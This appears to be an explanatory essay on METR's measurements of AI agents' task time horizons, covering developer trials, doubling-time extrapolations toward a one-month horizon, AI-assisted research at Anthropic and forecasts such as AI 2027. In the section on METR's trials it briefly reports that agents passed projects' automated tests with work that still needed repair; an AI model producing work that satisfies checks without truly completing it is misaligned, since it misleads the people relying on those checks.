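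Surveys are somewhat better evidence that the agents are useful. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. When asked separately about computing power, they chose a median of 30%. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to the combined help of a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But the respondents work at a company that sells such agents, and none of them had to make these trades.

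Agents can be very useful and have little autonomy. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up only a minimal part of what its agents wrote. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

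### METR's trials with developers

METR also ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure how AI affects people's work. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. They were 19% slower with AI. This seemed hard to reconcile with METR's chart, which gave the best models of the time software horizons of about an hour.

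The trial, however, measured how long a person and the tools took together, while the chart records whether an agent can finish a job. METR explains in its January note that predicting one from the other requires knowing how much time people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model, checking its output and writing code by hand. On a job that takes 78 minutes without AI, a 19% slowdown adds about 15 minutes, and a few failed attempts could easily take that long. The developers also knew their projects well, unlike METR's baseliners.

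METR (2025) offered another explanation. It found that agents could pass a project's automated tests with work that still needed repair. The trial counted the time spent on these repairs, but METR's horizons don't.

The result applied to the tools of early 2025, and software horizons have become many times longer since. METR began a follow-up with newer tools, but by 2026 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

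Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. With all ten in the trial, AI would reduce the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back from the trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, AI would reduce the total from 12 hours to 11, a saving of only 8%. The more developers depend on AI, the more of these tasks they are likely to hold back, so the trial could miss much of the improvement.

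## How far can the trend be extended?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that agents would reach a time horizon of more than one month (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They called the extrapolation naive because the growth rate could change and their tasks might not represent real software work.

The horizon has since grown faster than the seven-month doubling time reported in "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks". At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon in February 2025 would have grown to about six hours by September 2026. By then, models could finish tasks on METR's latest task set that take people about 40 hours.

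### How long until a one-month horizon?

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

In May 2026, METR put a lower bound of 16 hours on Claude Mythos Preview's task horizon. Reaching one month of work, or 167 hours, would take another 3.4 doublings. That is about 12 months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 24 months at a doubling time of seven months. Agents would therefore get there in about spring 2027 or spring 2028, both earlier than the paper's range. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 leaves 2.1 doublings, or seven months at the faster rate, which also gives spring 2027.

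This date doesn't depend much on the exact starting point. If the horizon in September was 20 hours, the date moves back by one doubling, or 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would shift the date by less than a month. A lasting change in the growth rate would shift it much more.

The same formula applies to other kinds of work. A domain whose horizon is 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, so it lags by about 24 months at the faster rate and 46 at the slower one. But the lag stays constant only if both horizons grow at the same rate. The table starts with 40 hours for software and 24 minutes for the other domain:

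| | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Software, doubling every 3.6 months | 40 h | about 4,100 h |
| Other domain, same rate | 24 min | 41 h |
| Other domain, doubling every 7 months | 24 min | 4.3 h |

If the other domain's horizon grows at the same rate as software's, it reaches software's starting level in two years. At the slower rate, it still grows more than tenfold in that time, but the gap widens from 100-fold to more than 900-fold. A forecast for management or nursing therefore needs a growth rate measured in that field, which METR does not have.

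### AI help with AI research

Task horizons could grow faster if AI systems help researchers build better ones. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining how much this was already happening. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed internal benchmark results, data on staff and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

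The main published figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express quotes METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause this acceleration, and tentatively attributes 80% of it to AI assistance. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

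The estimate of 1.9 depends heavily on what METR compares. According to Lorica, it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but for a different reason. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that Ord argues Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

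Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises further limits named by METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research.

The acceleration is clearest in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. METR's chart of public models fits that reading, because its latest doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two recent rates METR published in January.

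Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responds to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic left unredacted. That's a fair answer to Ord, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

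Even if the true factor is 1.9, a constant speed-up shortens the doubling time only once, putting the horizon on a steeper exponential curve. For each doubling to take less time than the last, the speed-up from AI assistance has to keep growing. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or research ideas that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

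Horizon length may be a poor guide to when this feedback begins. The post *METR Time Horizons* guessed in early 2026 that AI companies would need models with horizons of about six months to double the speed of their research. If METR is right about Anthropic, a similar speed-up came when the best public models had horizons of about a week, some 25 times shorter. Anthropic's internal models were stronger than its public ones, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

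### Could the horizon become unbounded?

Task horizons could also grow faster because later doublings may require fewer new skills. To go from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, an agent has to plan, test its work and recover from mistakes, but going from three-month projects to six-month ones may require little more. When Kwa and colleagues announced their results, they observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps. An agent that had fully learned to string actions together might cope with a task of almost any length.

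Suppose each doubling of task length adds 10% less difficulty than the one before. The difficulty of all further doublings then has a finite sum:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

All the remaining doublings together are only ten times as hard as the first of them. If agents improve at a steady rate and that first doubling takes 3.6 months, they would complete all of them in 36 months. They would then succeed at least half the time on tasks of this kind, however long the tasks were. They could still fail up to half the time on these tasks, and could also fail at other kinds of work.

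The assumption that difficulty keeps levelling off is hard to test. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found ends at 30 minutes of human time, so a flat stretch among much longer tasks might end too. Very long projects may also require things that shorter ones don't, such as remembering why someone rejected a design two months earlier.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The most specific argument for slower growth is that developers cannot keep increasing reinforcement learning as quickly as they have, because they started with small amounts. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total stays fixed. It reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecast that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

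Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leaves task horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months, which puts agents about two years ahead of the old trend. If the doubling time then returned to seven months, agents would keep that lead but wouldn't extend it.

The November update shows no such slowdown so far, but one could still come in 2027. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and the doubling time returns to seven months in January 2027, agents would reach a one-month horizon around August 2027, only about three months later than without the slowdown. They would reach a one-year horizon (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2029 instead of spring 2028, a delay of more than a year.

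OpenAI has published figures that bear on this argument. They measure how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and Zvi discusses them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages, such as reinforcement learning. But pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so it could sustain growth after the gains from reinforcement learning run out. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

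Computing power will take longer to limit the trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, training compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and so did time horizons. Companies can keep buying more chips for a few years, but keeping up that pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Money doesn't seem to be the constraint yet. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Eightfold growth for two years would multiply revenue by 64, so that rate can't last long either.

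The agents are also getting more expensive to run. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use cost $2,400 a day, twice the cost of a skilled programmer's eight-hour day at METR's assumed $150 an hour. OpenAI reports that daily use at the 90th percentile cost $23,000, about double the September figure. If the median kept growing by 62% a month, it would reach nearly $800,000 a day within a year. Spending won't grow that much, so any progress that depends on such growth will have to slow down. These figures are at list prices, and running the models costs OpenAI less.

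Whether anyone would use an agent for very long tasks depends mostly on cost. At $150 an hour, paying a person to do a 167-hour task costs about $25,000. If an agent has an even chance of completing the task, and a person does the whole job whenever it fails, each attempt saves about $12,500 in labor on average. An attempt that costs more than this loses money on average, even if checking the result is free.

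### Why past points can't choose the curve

Exponential growth fitted METR's first results much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. But METR compared only a few simple shapes, and several other curves could pass close to the same points and separate later. The table starts from 16 hours, with a first doubling of 3.6 months:

| Time for each further doubling | Horizon after 12 months | One-month horizon reached after | Horizon after 36 months |
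|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 230 h | 11 months | Unbounded |
| The same | 160 h | 12 months | 8 working years |
| 10% more than the last | 130 h | 14 months | 15 working months |

After a year, the three horizons differ by less than a factor of two. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of more than 12, so another year of measurements might not distinguish the curves. After three years, agents on one curve can handle tasks of any length, while agents on another can handle tasks that take up to a little over a year.

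To choose between extrapolations of the trend, forecasters need evidence about its causes, such as how much AI assistance speeds up research or how much compute companies can still add. Even a perfect fit to past horizons would not show whether those causes will continue.

Whether progress looks exponential also depends partly on the unit of measurement. Lewis argues that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each additional unit always means the same increase. Steady gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, and the index could still be rising in a straight line if the horizon became unbounded.

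### How AI Futures uses the horizon

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, relies on task horizons to forecast when AI will take over much of AI research. Witkin quotes the group calling METR's set of tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The group's forecasters estimated the horizon agents would need to automate the programming in AI research, calculated when the trend would reach that horizon, and allowed for the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the last.

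The date when AI will automate research programming depends on the task horizon required, which is a matter of judgement. From 40 hours, a one-month horizon is 2.1 doublings away and a ten-year horizon is nine. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach the first in seven months and the second in 32. Two forecasters who agree about METR's chart can therefore disagree by two years about the date. Because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, forecasters also have to decide how much longer the horizon on them must be to make up for this.

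The original *AI 2027* curve did better at first than people expected. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the curve required four hours by the end of the year, and took this as strong evidence against it. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in spring 2026, only a few months late. But the curve steepens, and by Naam's account it had reached tasks that take months by November 2026. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after Mythos Preview, it was only about 15 hours by then, and the curve was too high by a factor of more than 20.

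Other forecasters have expected both too much progress and too little. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments that more reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, and the horizon reported for September's models, a working week, is at about the top of her range.

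### What a one-month horizon would mean

An agent with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks would have about an even chance of completing a self-contained software project that takes a skilled newcomer 167 hours. If its 80% horizon were four to six times shorter, as it was for the models in the 2025 paper, it would complete four out of five projects that take 28 to 42 hours. Such an agent could build or rewrite substantial programs with little help, and could do far more in cybersecurity and AI research, the areas METR worries about most.

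Someone who already knows the project might need between nine and 33 hours instead of 167, if the five- to 18-fold difference in METR's small comparison also holds for long projects.

An agent with a one-month horizon also can't necessarily do a month of someone's job. Most jobs consist of many shorter tasks that interrupt each other, and few employees spend 167 hours on one self-contained problem. An agent could complete a month-long programming project and still be a poor employee because it misreads colleagues' requests or works on the wrong thing. Conversely, an agent could take over much of a job made up of one-hour tasks long before its horizon reached one month.

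Tests of current models on real work point to the same problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capability index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

It may be hard to tell when agents reach a one-month horizon. Because timing people on month-long tasks is expensive, the first claims will probably rely on estimated human times. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be, agents will seem to reach that horizon one doubling time too early.
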